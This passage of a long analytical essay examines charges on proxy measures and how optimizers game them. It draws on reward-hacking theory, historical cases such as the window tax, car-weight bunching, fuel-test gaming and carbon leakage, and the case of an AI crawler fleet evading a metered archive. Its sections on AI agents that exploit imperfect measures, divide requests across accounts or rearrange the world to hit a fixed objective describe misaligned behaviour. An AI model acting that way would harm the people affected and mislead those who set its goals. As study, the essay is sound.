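Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Someone who checked at that point would think the objective was a good one. But if the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the total falls to 14.1.

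Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns on each attribute can satisfy the first condition.

A charge usually omits some attributes, and its base usually stays fixed between revisions, but the pressure it exerts is limited. The agent in the theorem pursues the measured attributes regardless of what happens to everything else, whereas the fleet will never spend more than the charge to avoid paying it. The archive's fleet is also trying to collect records, so it stops moving requests once the mirror becomes too difficult to use. Harm to the mirror's readers has a limit too, because the server can do no worse than fail. The theorem therefore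 does not imply that the archive's charge will cause unlimited damage.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that small improvements in the measured score bring real improvements if the objective covers the attributes that matter most in the current state and the agent does not waste resources. A small charge on an activity with *gL* well below *h* works similarly.

### Measures that cannot mislead

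*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that few imperfect measures could serve as a base that never rewards the wrong choice. In the paper's terms, a true reward and a proxy are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

A hypothetical robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward still never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one. In this example, the owner can safely leave rooms out of the reward only if together they are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

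That safety disappears when an agent can mix its policies freely. For example, suppose three ways of collecting records have bills of $0, $6 and $10 and harms of $0, $4 and $10, so the bill and the harm rank them in the same order. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the cheapest and the most expensive, its expected bill and expected harm are both $5. On average, it pays less than it would with the middle option and does more harm. To prevent every such reversal, the proxy has to match the true reward in proportion as well as in order.

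Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The same is true if only policies that score nearly as well as possible are allowed. But for a finite set of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists.

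The negative result assumes that an agent can mix its options in any proportion, which is generally true under a charge. The fleet can do this without randomizing, by sending any fraction of its requests by any route. If the fleet's objective (value minus bill) is compared with society's (value minus harm), an imperfect base will almost always make the two rank some pair of choices in opposite orders. An archive that sold only a few fixed packages of access could rule out many mixtures, but it might not be able to meter the safe proxy that exists for those packages.

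The theorem also doesn't show how bad the reversals are, or whether an agent would ever encounter them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A charge with *k* = 9 fails their test but still brings most of the possible benefit.

### Newer results on capable agents

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI agents. The quality of an agent's work has many dimensions, an evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the dimensions. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designer values. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions, with some exceptions when effort turns into quality differently across dimensions.

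The theorem guarantees some loss, but the loss can be small. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, only one is measured, and quality on each rises with the square root of the hours spent on it. If the agent gives the unmeasured dimension half the weight of the measured one, it will spend eight of ten hours on the measured dimension and two on the other, when five each would be best. Total quality is then only about 5% below its maximum.

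Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because an agent can use one tool's output badly in another. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator who can check five dimensions per tool would cover about 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Most of the new dimensions might be trivial, though. Wang and Huang infer that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, but their main theorem proves only that some distortion exists.

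A charge on requests covers few dimensions, and a fleet that responds to prices satisfies the assumption that the agent optimizes. The assumption of a fixed effort budget fits less well. In the model, any effort the agent takes from one dimension goes to another, but a company facing a charge can also reduce its total activity, as the archive's fleet does when it cuts its total use from 10 units to 9.

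Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect the danger to capability. They study agents that know their environment well enough to maximize a fixed objective based on outcomes. Their benchmark for safety is the value that an agent with no information would preserve. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does little damage, while a highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between those two extremes.

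Under their conditions, the designer of a highly capable agent would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want to avoid catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. More optimization therefore helps up to a point and then does harm, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

A charge resembles the setting of this result in having a fixed measure, but differs in most other ways. The archive's fee is one term in the objective of a fleet whose main goal is to get records, and it applies to an action (sending a request), not to the final state of the world. The archive can also change its prices when it notices a problem. There is also little reason to think that the mirror's failure would count as a catastrophe in this sense. The result would be more relevant to an agent that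 managed a large system and relied mainly on a fixed price list to decide what to avoid.

### Do better optimizers make charges worse?

If a more capable agent finds it easier to use uncharged routes, it has a lower *k* and a higher diversion ratio. A charge that worked on less capable agents could then backfire on more capable ones, even at the same price. There is good reason to expect *k* to fall, because agents can probe a price list with little effort. Wang and Huang quote Lin, the former lead of the Qwen team, who warns that better tools make models more useful but also give them more ways to optimize the wrong thing.

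A better optimizer can also find less costly ways to do less harm, such as planning its searches, recognizing duplicates and working from pages it already has. In the archive example, cutting total use by *r* units costs the fleet *r*²/2 in lost value. Suppose instead that the cost is *br*²/2, where a lower *b* means the fleet loses less value when it makes fewer requests. The diversion ratio becomes *b*/(*b* + *k*), which depends only on the ratio of *b* to *k*. If greater skill halves both, the diversion ratio doesn't change, but the fleet responds twice as strongly to the same charge.

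With the harms in the example, a small charge reduces total harm whenever *k* is more than half of *b*. If the mirror did no more harm per unit than the archive, the charge would reduce harm at any positive *k*. Greater skill therefore makes a charge dangerous only when agents improve at avoidance much faster than at saving requests, and the route they switch to is more harmful than the one they leave.

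The theorems don't establish whether the cost of avoidance or the cost of saving requests will fall faster. Avoidance has an advantage because it only has to change a count, whereas a fleet that needs a certain set of records cannot keep reducing its requests indefinitely. But where many requests are repeats, as in the original example, ways to save requests may be easier to find.

The archive could not tell from its own meter whether a fleet had cut its use or moved it to the mirror. Under a charge of 1, a fleet with *b* = 1 and *k* = 1/9 gives up one unit of use and moves nine to the mirror, while a fleet with *b* = 1/9 and *k* = 1 gives up nine and moves one. Both disappear from the archive's records and pay nothing, but the first does harm of 13.5 and the second 1.5.

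## What taxpayers and polluters did when the base was a proxy

Researchers who study real charges have the same problem as the archive has with its meter, so they look for a second measurement that the payer had no reason to manipulate. They have weighed rubbish that a city charged for by the bag, and used satellites to measure air pollution on days when ground monitors were off. When they have no second measurement, they look for suspicious patterns in the original data.

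### Bricked-up windows

England taxed windows from 1696 to 1851 as a way to tax wealth, not a harm. Parliament used the number of windows as a proxy for a house's value, and that value as a proxy for what the occupant could afford. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had required them to enter people's homes. But the count was a poor guide to wealth. Adam Smith complained that a country house rented at £10 might have more windows than a London house rented at £500.

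From 1747, the occupant of a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. With 10 to 14 windows, the occupant paid sixpence for every window, including the first nine. The tenth window therefore raised the tax from nothing to 5 shillings a year, a jump that economists call a notch. The average annual income was then a little under £20. The rate rose again at 15 windows and at 20.

Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Of these houses, 18.8% had nine windows, while 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. Without the tax, the three shares should have been about equal. Similar spikes appear at 14 and 19 windows. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the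 earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so local building habits may explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to have produced a spike just below the new threshold.

Bricking up a window made a family look poorer for tax purposes without changing its wealth, and the family lost light and air. To estimate this loss, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households that each chose the best number of windows for themselves, and adjusted the simulation until it resembled the records. In their model, the tax reduced the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1. The loss from having too few windows equaled 62% of the tax paid by households that settled at a notch, and 13.4% of the tax paid by all households together. Households that stopped at nine windows paid no window tax, so their loss raised no revenue.

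The window tax may also have created a new harm. A physician traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families lived with almost every window blocked up. A reviewer of the paper advised taking the physician's opinion "with a grain of salt", but in 1846 medical officers petitioned Parliament to abolish the tax on the grounds that it damaged health.

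Some householders evaded the window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had gone. In 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that a householder reopened without notice, and evasion apparently fell a great deal. Householders could still legally avoid the tax by keeping windows blocked.

### Heavier cars

Japan sets fuel-economy targets for new cars that get easier in steps as weight increases. Under the older of two recent schedules, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at or just above that weight. Each carmaker has to meet the average target for the cars it sells. A 1,510 kg car that goes 11 kilometres on a litre therefore counts against its maker. If the maker adds 10 kg, the car counts in the maker's favour, though it probably burns slightly more fuel.

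Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for models that piled up at these steps. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models at each weight, leaving out the steps, and then compared each step with the curve (the 2014 working-paper version describes the method in detail). At 1,520 kg they found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kg about 8.5 times as many. When the government introduced a schedule with different steps in 2009, the pile-ups moved to the new weights. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rules made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. They assume that no car moved up more than one step, so the true increase may be larger.

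The extra weight works against the purpose of the rules because heavier cars use more fuel. It also endangers pedestrians and people in other cars. In a rough calculation, Ito and Sallee estimate that it causes about 100 additional deaths over the life of each year's 5 million new cars. This assumes that the heavier models' share of sales matches their share of all models.

Heavier cars got easier targets because improving them to meet a single target for all cars might cost far more than improving light ones. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports that the weight-based rules were more efficient than a single target alone, but twice as costly as a single target under which carmakers could trade credits. A base with a known defect can therefore still be better than some alternatives.

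### Better results in the laboratory

The Japanese carmakers made real changes to their cars, while European carmakers found ways to improve their results on the laboratory test that determines a car's official fuel rating. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) measured how far these ratings had diverged from fuel use on the road. According to a research brief on the paper, no European policy depended directly on the ratings before 2007. Since then, both EU standards and national tax schemes have rewarded low ratings.

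The second measurement was the fuel that drivers used on the road, based on records from TravelCard, a Dutch company. The trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases quotes Reynaert as saying that real consumption differed from the test result by about 10% in 2004, which he considered normal, and that the gap later grew to about 40%.

A gap of that size can cancel most of an apparent improvement. Suppose an old model is rated at 8 litres per 100 kilometres and a new one at 6. With a gap of 10%, the old model used 8.8 litres on the road. With a gap of 40%, the new one uses 8.4, so the driver saves only 0.4 litres rather than the 2 implied by the ratings. When the gap widens from 10% to 40%, the rating has to fall by about 21% before a car burns any less fuel.

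Much of the gap between test and on-road emissions came from legal choices about how to run the test. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that carmakers' use of flexibilities in the test procedure accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002 and 24 in 2014. It attributes about 8 more points to running tests with auxiliary equipment switched off, and 3 to technology that cuts emissions more in the test than on the road. These are all avoidance. Some cars also detected the test and illegally switched to a low-emission mode, which is evasion.

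Reynaert and Sallee also simulated the effect on buyers. Gaming misleads buyers about fuel use, but it saves carmakers money, some of which they pass on through lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gain overall even if they believe the ratings, so neither buyers nor carmakers have much reason to object. The people harmed by the extra emissions have no part in the sale, just as the households under Pigou's factory smoke had no part in the owner's contracts.

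### Rubbish by the bag

In July 1992, Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging 80 cents for each 32-gallon bag of household rubbish. The city wanted to send less rubbish to landfill, so the number of bags was a proxy for the amount. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1994), in *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection*, counted and weighed what 75 households put out for four weeks before the fee began and four weeks after.

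Under a per-bag charge, the number of bags per person fell by 37%, but the weight of the rubbish fell by only 14%. Households packed more into each bag, raising its average weight from 14.8 pounds to 19.5. People call this the Seattle Stomp, after one of the first cities to charge by the bag. It lowers the household's bill but doesn't save landfill space, because the collectors compact the rubbish anyway.

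The weight of rubbish collected fell by 1.52 pounds per person per week, from 10.89. Extra recycling, which the city collected free of charge, accounts for 38% of the fall. Fullerton and Kinnaman attribute another 28%, or 0.42 pounds, to dumping. The rest may have come from composting, less packaging or undetected dumping. Counting the dumped rubbish, the total fell by 1.10 pounds, or about 10%, so only about a quarter of the 37% fall in the number of bags was a real reduction.

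The estimate for dumping is shaky because nobody watched households dump anything. Fullerton and Kinnaman suspected a household if it reported using "other" means to reduce its rubbish and put none out during the four weeks after the fee began. Four households met both conditions. A few more put out nothing but did not mention other means. The published article, *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag* (1996), attributes 28% to 43% of the measured reduction in rubbish to dumping, and the upper figure applies if these additional households were dumping too. In that case, the real fall in rubbish was about 8%.

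Even the estimated fall of 8% could be too high. In the five years before the fee, people across the city threw away 0.88 pounds less per week in September than in June. Fullerton and Kinnaman did not adjust for this because they thought students and garden waste could explain much of it, and their sample left out both. If ordinary households also threw away less in September, the fee achieved less than it seemed to. The sample was richer and better educated than the city as a whole, and only 97 of the 400 invited households agreed to take part.

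The damage from dumping depends on where the rubbish goes. It may be slight if someone uses an employer's skip with permission, but not if they leave the rubbish on a country road or burn it in the garden. The diversion ratio from the previous section gives a rough test of whether the fee reduced total harm. With 0.28 pounds dumped for each pound that disappeared from the kerb, it did unless a dumped pound did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a collected one. If the ratio was 0.43, the limit is about 2.3 times. Both limits treat recycling and composting as harmless. The harm per pound from a few bags left along a road might well exceed either limit.

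### Unwatched days and unregulated water

The American Clean Air Act relies on ground monitors to show whether an area meets air-quality standards, and some of them run only every sixth day. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air in areas with these monitors was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Zou attributes the gap to polluters briefly reducing pollution on monitored days, especially when a city is at high risk of violating the standards. Cities also issue more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments help coordinate the effort. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tend to have wood-product factories or mines.

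Cleaner air on one day in six is a benefit, but monitoring only on that day overstates it. Suppose a city cuts pollution by 12% on monitored days and changes nothing on the others. The monitors record a 12% improvement, while the average over all days improves by 2%. If factories catch up on delayed work during the other five days, even that 2% may disappear.

Pollution monitors sometimes shut down when a reading would be inconvenient. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

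A factory can also reduce its air emissions by releasing the pollution into water or the ground. Economists have studied whether the Clean Air Act causes this since at least Greenstone's *Estimating regulation-induced substitution* (2003). The Act regulates air emissions more strictly in some counties than in others, so economists can compare plants under stricter and looser rules. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson 2019) uses the federal Toxic Release Inventory to estimate that regulated plants increased their water emissions by 105% and their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%. If both figures describe the same plants, air emissions fell by about 26%.

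How serious the doubling of water emissions is depends on how much plants released into air and water to begin with. A plant that first released 100 tonnes into the air and 10 into water would remove 26 tonnes from the air and add 10.5 to the water, a diversion ratio of 0.4 tonnes added to water per tonne removed from the air. If it had first released only one tonne into water, the ratio would be 0.04. The harm also depends on where the pollution ends up, since a tonne in a river may do more or less harm than a tonne in the air.

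Companies also shifted emissions between their own plants. In a 2016 draft of the same study, Gibson estimates that regulating an average plant raised air emissions by 13% at the same company's unregulated plants, and that these increases offset 57% of the reductions by regulated companies. Soliman's *Intrafirm Leakage* finds that spillovers to unregulated plants and plant relocations completely offset the reductions from the Act's ozone rules. Some of this pollution moved to places where the rules did not apply, as can also happen when a company moves production abroad.

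### How much of the gain was real

The table sorts the six cases by the responses that an agent can make to a charge.

| Case | Main responses | Change in the count | Change in the harm or other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English window tax | Change the measurement | Windows down 13% in a simulation | No fall in wealth; darker homes |
| Japanese fuel-economy rules | Change the measurement | About 10% of models moved to easier targets | Those models heavier, thirstier and more dangerous to others |
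| European fuel ratings | Change the measurement | Gap with real driving up from about 10% to 40% | Fuel use fell much less than the ratings |
| Charlottesville bag fee | Do less; change the measurement; switch to dumping | Bags down 37% | Rubbish down about 8% to 10% |
| American air monitoring | Move pollution in time | Cleaner air on monitored days | Worse air on the other days |
| American air-emission rules | Switch to water; move to other plants | Air emissions at regulated plants down about 26% | Water emissions doubled; other plants offset 57% of the air reduction |

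Three of the cases allow an estimate of how much of the apparent gain was real. For the bag fee, the real share was about a quarter after allowing for compacting and dumping. It was similar for the European fuel ratings, where gaming produced an estimated 75% of the apparent improvement. For the air-emission rules it was 43%, before subtracting any harm from the additional water pollution. These shares are not strictly comparable, because the apparent gain was fewer bags in Charlottesville, better laboratory ratings in Europe and lower emissions under the Clean Air Act.

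The cases suggest why some charges work better than others. Charlottesville already collected recycling from the kerb at no charge, so households had an easy way to throw less away. The window tax was aimed at wealth, which nobody would give up to save a few shillings, so bricking or boarding up windows was almost the only way to respond. In Europe, carmakers could improve a fuel rating by building better engines or by getting better test results from the same ones, and the second was presumably cheaper. This fits the previous section's result that the diversion ratio depends on the cost of avoidance relative to the cost of doing less.

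### From people to optimizing agents

Only the window tax and the bag fee were charges. The other cases involved standards, although some European countries also based taxes on the ratings. A standard gives a company a large reward for crossing a threshold and often none for going further, so the bunching at Japan's weight steps is probably larger than a charge at a constant rate would produce. But a constant-rate charge would give every payer some reason to change the measured base, even those far from any threshold.

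Researchers are also more likely to study a rule if they suspect gaming, so charges that work get less attention. Charges on directly measured emissions may have a much better record. Even in this literature, some researchers who looked for gaming found little. The Clean Air Act exempts small enough firms, but Ito and Sallee cite work by Becker and Henderson that found no evidence of firms manipulating their size to qualify. Fullerton and Kinnaman cite interviews with officials in 14 communities that charged for rubbish by quantity. Four reported significant problems with dumping, four minor ones, and six no notable ones.

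People also pass up chances to save money. In Charlottesville, 71 of the 75 households did not meet the test for dumping, although the fee gave them all a reason to dump. The amounts were small, since the average person saved about 22 cents a week by putting out fewer bags. Some households may have thought dumping was wrong, and others may have feared getting caught. A court convicted one local person who kept using a commercial dumpster after a warning. An agent that only minimized its bill would dump a bag whenever the trip and any likely fine together cost less than the 80-cent fee.

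The window tax allows a more direct comparison between people and optimizers, because every household in Oates and Schwab's simulation chose its best option. No simulated household had 10 or 15 windows, since the extra window was never worth the jump in tax. In the real records, 4.2% of houses had 10 windows and 1.6% had 15. Some of those occupants may have had an unusual need for light or found it expensive to block a window, and others may never have worked out whether the extra window was worth the tax.

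## Emissions leakage across borders

Companies responded to the American air rules partly by shifting pollution to their unregulated plants. A carbon price that applies in only one country gives them a similar reason to shift emissions abroad. Economists call this shift carbon leakage. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, so a cut in one country doesn't reduce warming if emissions elsewhere rise by the same amount.

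### The leakage rate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defines the leakage rate as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the fall in emissions inside those countries (quoted in Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*).

Suppose a carbon tax leads European mills to make 50 tonnes less steel, and each tonne would have released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. European emissions fall by 100 tonnes. Foreign mills fill part of the gap by making 20 more tonnes of steel, but they release 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, so their emissions rise by 50 tonnes. The leakage rate is 50%, even though only 40% of the lost production moved abroad. Global emissions fall by 50 tonnes, half the reduction measured in Europe. If the leakage rate were above 100%,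 the tax would raise global emissions.

The leakage rate is the diversion ratio *L* when both activities are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same harm on either side of the border, so *g* equals *h* and the best charge, *h* − *gL*, becomes *h*(1 − *L*). If a tonne does €100 of harm and half of any further cut would leak, the best charge is €50.

### How emissions cross a border

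A company can move production to a plant it owns abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals that do not pay the charge. Both can happen within months if foreign plants have spare capacity, or over decades as owners build new plants abroad and let the old ones wear out.

Emissions can also rise abroad without any factory moving. Countries that tax carbon buy less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world fuel prices, and other countries then burn more. Buyers and sellers can instead rearrange their contracts so that, on paper, the cleaner goods go to the place with the charge, while the same plants keep producing the same goods.

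Leakage can also be negative. In a model by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, a multinational's foreign emissions rise if it can replace European production with foreign production more easily than its customers can do without the product. Otherwise, the charge raises its costs and prices worldwide, so it sells less and its emissions fall abroad as well as in Europe. A company may also develop cleaner technology for its European plants and then install it everywhere.

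### What happened in European industry

The EU emissions trading system began in 2005. Power stations and factories must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances, so emissions have a price. The system covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions.

Estimates from economic models varied too widely to be much help in predicting leakage from policies of this kind. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that simulations of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialized countries' emissions, produced leakage rates from below zero to 100%, depending on the assumptions.

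Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested for leakage using emissions data from 1,122 multinationals for 2007 to 2014. The trading system covered 261 of them. If it had pushed emissions abroad, Europe's share of each company's emissions should have fallen more at the regulated companies than at the others. They found no evidence of this, even among companies that the European Commission considered most at risk, and they rule out a leakage rate above 14%. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe.

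That study could detect only leakage within a company, not sales lost to foreign rivals. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, examined the carbon embodied in traded goods, which would also reflect lost sales, and they too found no evidence of leakage. Similarly, a study of French manufacturers, summarized by the asset manager Mirova, found that regulated companies cut their emissions by 14% to 16% without significantly increasing their imports.

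Some evidence suggests that companies that could move easily behaved differently. Aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann (2019) found that the system increased regulated manufacturers' fixed assets in Europe by 12.1% on average, but by only 2.1% for one group of multinationals. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite Koch and Basse Mama, who found that the system encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad. The effect came mostly from a small group of companies with relatively little capital tied up in plant.

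### Why so little leaked

One reason is that the price was low. In the system's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued too many allowances and companies could not save them for later, so allowances became very cheap.

Factories also received many of their allowances free. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes and gets 90 free allowances, which it would lose if it closed. Moving abroad would save it the cost of only 10 allowances. But if it stays and cuts its emissions by one tonne, it saves the full price of an allowance. Free allowances therefore make leaving less attractive while preserving the incentive to cut emissions.

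Transport costs and existing factories also discouraged companies from moving. Suppose making a tonne of cement releases 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and shipping a tonne from abroad costs €20. If cement otherwise costs the same in both places, a carbon price of €10 adds only €7 to the cost of a tonne of European cement, so importing doesn't pay. It starts to pay at a carbon price of about €29. A company that has already paid for a kiln in Europe and would have to build another abroad needs a still higher carbon price to make moving worthwhile.

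These protections have weakened. S&P Global (2026) put the average allowance price for the first quarter of 2026 at €77.64, which would add about €54 to the tonne of cement in the example. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that the reassuring studies assumed market conditions that EU climate policy could rapidly change. The multinational data end in 2014 and the French data in 2012, so neither study shows how companies respond to a price this high.

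### California's imported electricity

Electricity is much easier to move than cement. California shares a grid with the rest of the American West, and when it passed its climate law in 2006, it was importing almost 18% of its power. Those imports accounted for more than half of the emissions from the electricity it used. The state cannot regulate power stations in Arizona or Oregon, so since 2013 it has charged the companies that import electricity from them.

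*Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* (Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant, 2021) explains how importers can avoid this charge. An importer that can show where its power came from pays for that source's emissions. Otherwise it pays for a default 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Suppose a utility buys 1,000 megawatt-hours from a coal plant that emits 1,000 tonnes to produce them. At $17 a tonne, it owes $17,000 if it reports the source, or about $7,300 at the default rate if it doesn't. If it buys from a dam in Oregon instead, and the dam's old customers buy the coal power, it owes nothing, even though both plants run exactly as before. Economists call this resource shuffling.

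California first proposed to ban shuffling, but the ban proved impossible to implement, and the state issued a list of permitted practices. Cullenward (2014), in *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, writes that the exemptions cover a broad series of activities.

Fowlie and colleagues simulated the western grid for 2019. With a charge on every western power station, emissions were 19,460 tonnes an hour. With a charge only on California's own plants, they were 27,890, and adding the state's border charge made no noticeable difference. Actual emissions that year were 8% below the simulation, and California imported less power than the model predicted. They suggest that regulations and operating constraints limited the shuffling. Their model also left out some costs of running power stations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of those limits alone.

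The usual leakage rate does not work for shuffling, because the emissions of California's own plants need not change. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, instead compare the fall in the emissions that California charges for with the fall in emissions across the western grid. In the dam example, charged emissions fall by 1,000 tonnes and grid emissions do not fall, so leakage is 100%. In their simulation of 2013, charged emissions fell by 12.9 million tonnes, of which 11.8 million came from imports, while emissions across the grid fell by only about 0.7 million.

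Lo Prete and colleagues then estimated what actually happened by comparing western power stations with similar ones on other American grids. The table lists their results with those for European industry and for a carbon market covering power stations in the north-eastern United States. Lo Prete and colleagues took the north-eastern figures from earlier studies. The methods differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

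| Activity | Leakage in models | Leakage estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European industry | Below zero to 100% (for Kyoto targets) | None found; above 14% ruled out within multinationals |
| North-eastern power | 90% to 100% | About 50% in one study, 43% to 85% in another |
| California power, 2013 | 95.5% | 41% to 218% |
| California power, 2016 | 83.3% | 17% to 177% |

The California ranges are too wide to confirm or refute the forecasts. They also include only the seasons and times of day when output changed in the direction that leakage would produce, which makes them more likely to show leakage. The north-eastern results are stronger evidence that leakage is greater in electricity than in manufacturing, though smaller than the models predicted.

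CARB's *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector*, published by California's air regulator in 2020, reports no evidence of shuffling. It cites falling emissions across the West and the closure of two-thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California. But cheap gas and renewable power were also lowering emissions, so the fall doesn't show what would have happened without the charge. CARB did find leakage in one short-term power market in 2015, and the market's operator later changed its accounting.

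### Europe's charge at the border

The EU addresses leakage through the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. According to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, the charge took effect on 1 January 2026, but importers cannot buy the certificates they need until February 2027 and do not have to surrender any until that September. The EU is also starting to withdraw free allowances from European producers of the same goods. The charge does not apply to exports, so a European steel mill selling to Brazil still competes with mills that may pay nothing for carbon.

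An importer can declare a producer's verified emissions or use a default value for the product and its country of origin. The EU adds 10% to most default values in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, to encourage importers to report actual emissions. Suppose the default for a country's steel is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, or 2.2 with the 2026 mark-up. A mill that emits 1.5 tonnes will have its emissions verified. A mill that emits 3 will use the default and avoid paying for 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. The dirtier mill will still save in 2028, when the marked-up default reaches 2.6. The two mills could also shuffle their sales, with the cleaner one supplying Europe and the dirtier one supplying everyone else.

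On 1 December 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the charge. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the charge would cover 417 more products from 2028, mostly goods with a high steel or aluminium content. A foreign manufacturer could otherwise avoid the charge by turning steel into screws before shipping it. Online sellers would need certificates for every sale of covered goods, however small, so that they could not avoid the charge by splitting up deliveries. Splitting deliveries is the same trick as dividing the archive fleet's requests among 100 accounts. Both institutions still had to adopt the deal formally.

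The deal also includes measures against resource shuffling. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes each side's negotiating position. The Council wanted to target producers with several sites that deliberately send their cleanest output to Europe and have no plan to clean up the rest. Intent is hard to prove, and California's ban had already failed. Parliament wanted to require country-wide default values for high-risk products and origins. In the California simulation, a uniform default reduced leakage only when it was set high, and it would have charged clean producers for emissions they did not cause.

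### What carries over to computing

Computing has no comparable record yet. Faivre and Cen only predict that AI companies will relocate, and Virginia's tax is too new to show whether they will. The claims below are therefore inferences from steel and power.

Computing work, like electricity but unlike cement, can be sent over a network at little cost. Suppose a job uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $11 to its cost. If sending the data to another state costs $2, and a data centre there has capacity at the same price, the job will move. A training run can tolerate the delay of using distant machines, but a voice assistant may need to run near its users to answer quickly. Data-protection rules may also keep some work, such as processing medical records, within a country.

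The machines themselves are harder to move. Suppose a chip draws one kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour. The tax adds about half a percent to that price, too little to make the owner leave the chip idle. If one customer's job moves away, the owner will probably rent the chip to someone else, and Virginia's electricity use will hardly change. Over several years, though, the owner has to replace its chips and could put the new ones elsewhere, if it can get a site and power there. Export controls on advanced chips rule out some countries.

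A company could also shuffle its computing. If a state taxed electricity for AI but not for other computing, a cloud provider could run its AI jobs in another state and move other jobs in to replace them. If a state charged for the carbon content of a data centre's power, the provider could assign its wind and solar contracts to the data centres in that state. Its total electricity use and emissions might not change in either case. Software already distributes jobs among data centres, so moving them could be easier than rearranging power contracts in the West.

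Moving the work is not always harmful, however. A tax that pushed a data centre from a dry region to a wet one could reduce the harm even if the data centre used as much water as before. To distinguish such a move from shuffling, officials would need records of what the company runs and consumes in every region, not just the taxed one.

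## Trading algorithms and metered computing under a charge

Some software already operates under charges on a proxy. In 2012 France began to tax share purchases and, separately, orders cancelled by high-frequency traders, whose programs send and withdraw orders within fractions of a second. Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger and run programs on it, has charged for each operation since its launch in 2015. More recently, some websites have begun to charge crawlers for each page or make them solve a puzzle first. In all three cases people still choose the strategy, but a program carries it out many thousands of times and can change it quickly.

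### France's tax on share purchases

Anyone who buys shares in a French company worth more than €1 billion owes the share tax. The rate was 0.2% of the price in August 2012 and rose to 0.3% in 2017. According to AMAFI's *Taxe sur les transactions financières* (2026), a guide from a French financial industry association, the rate has been 0.4% since April 2025.

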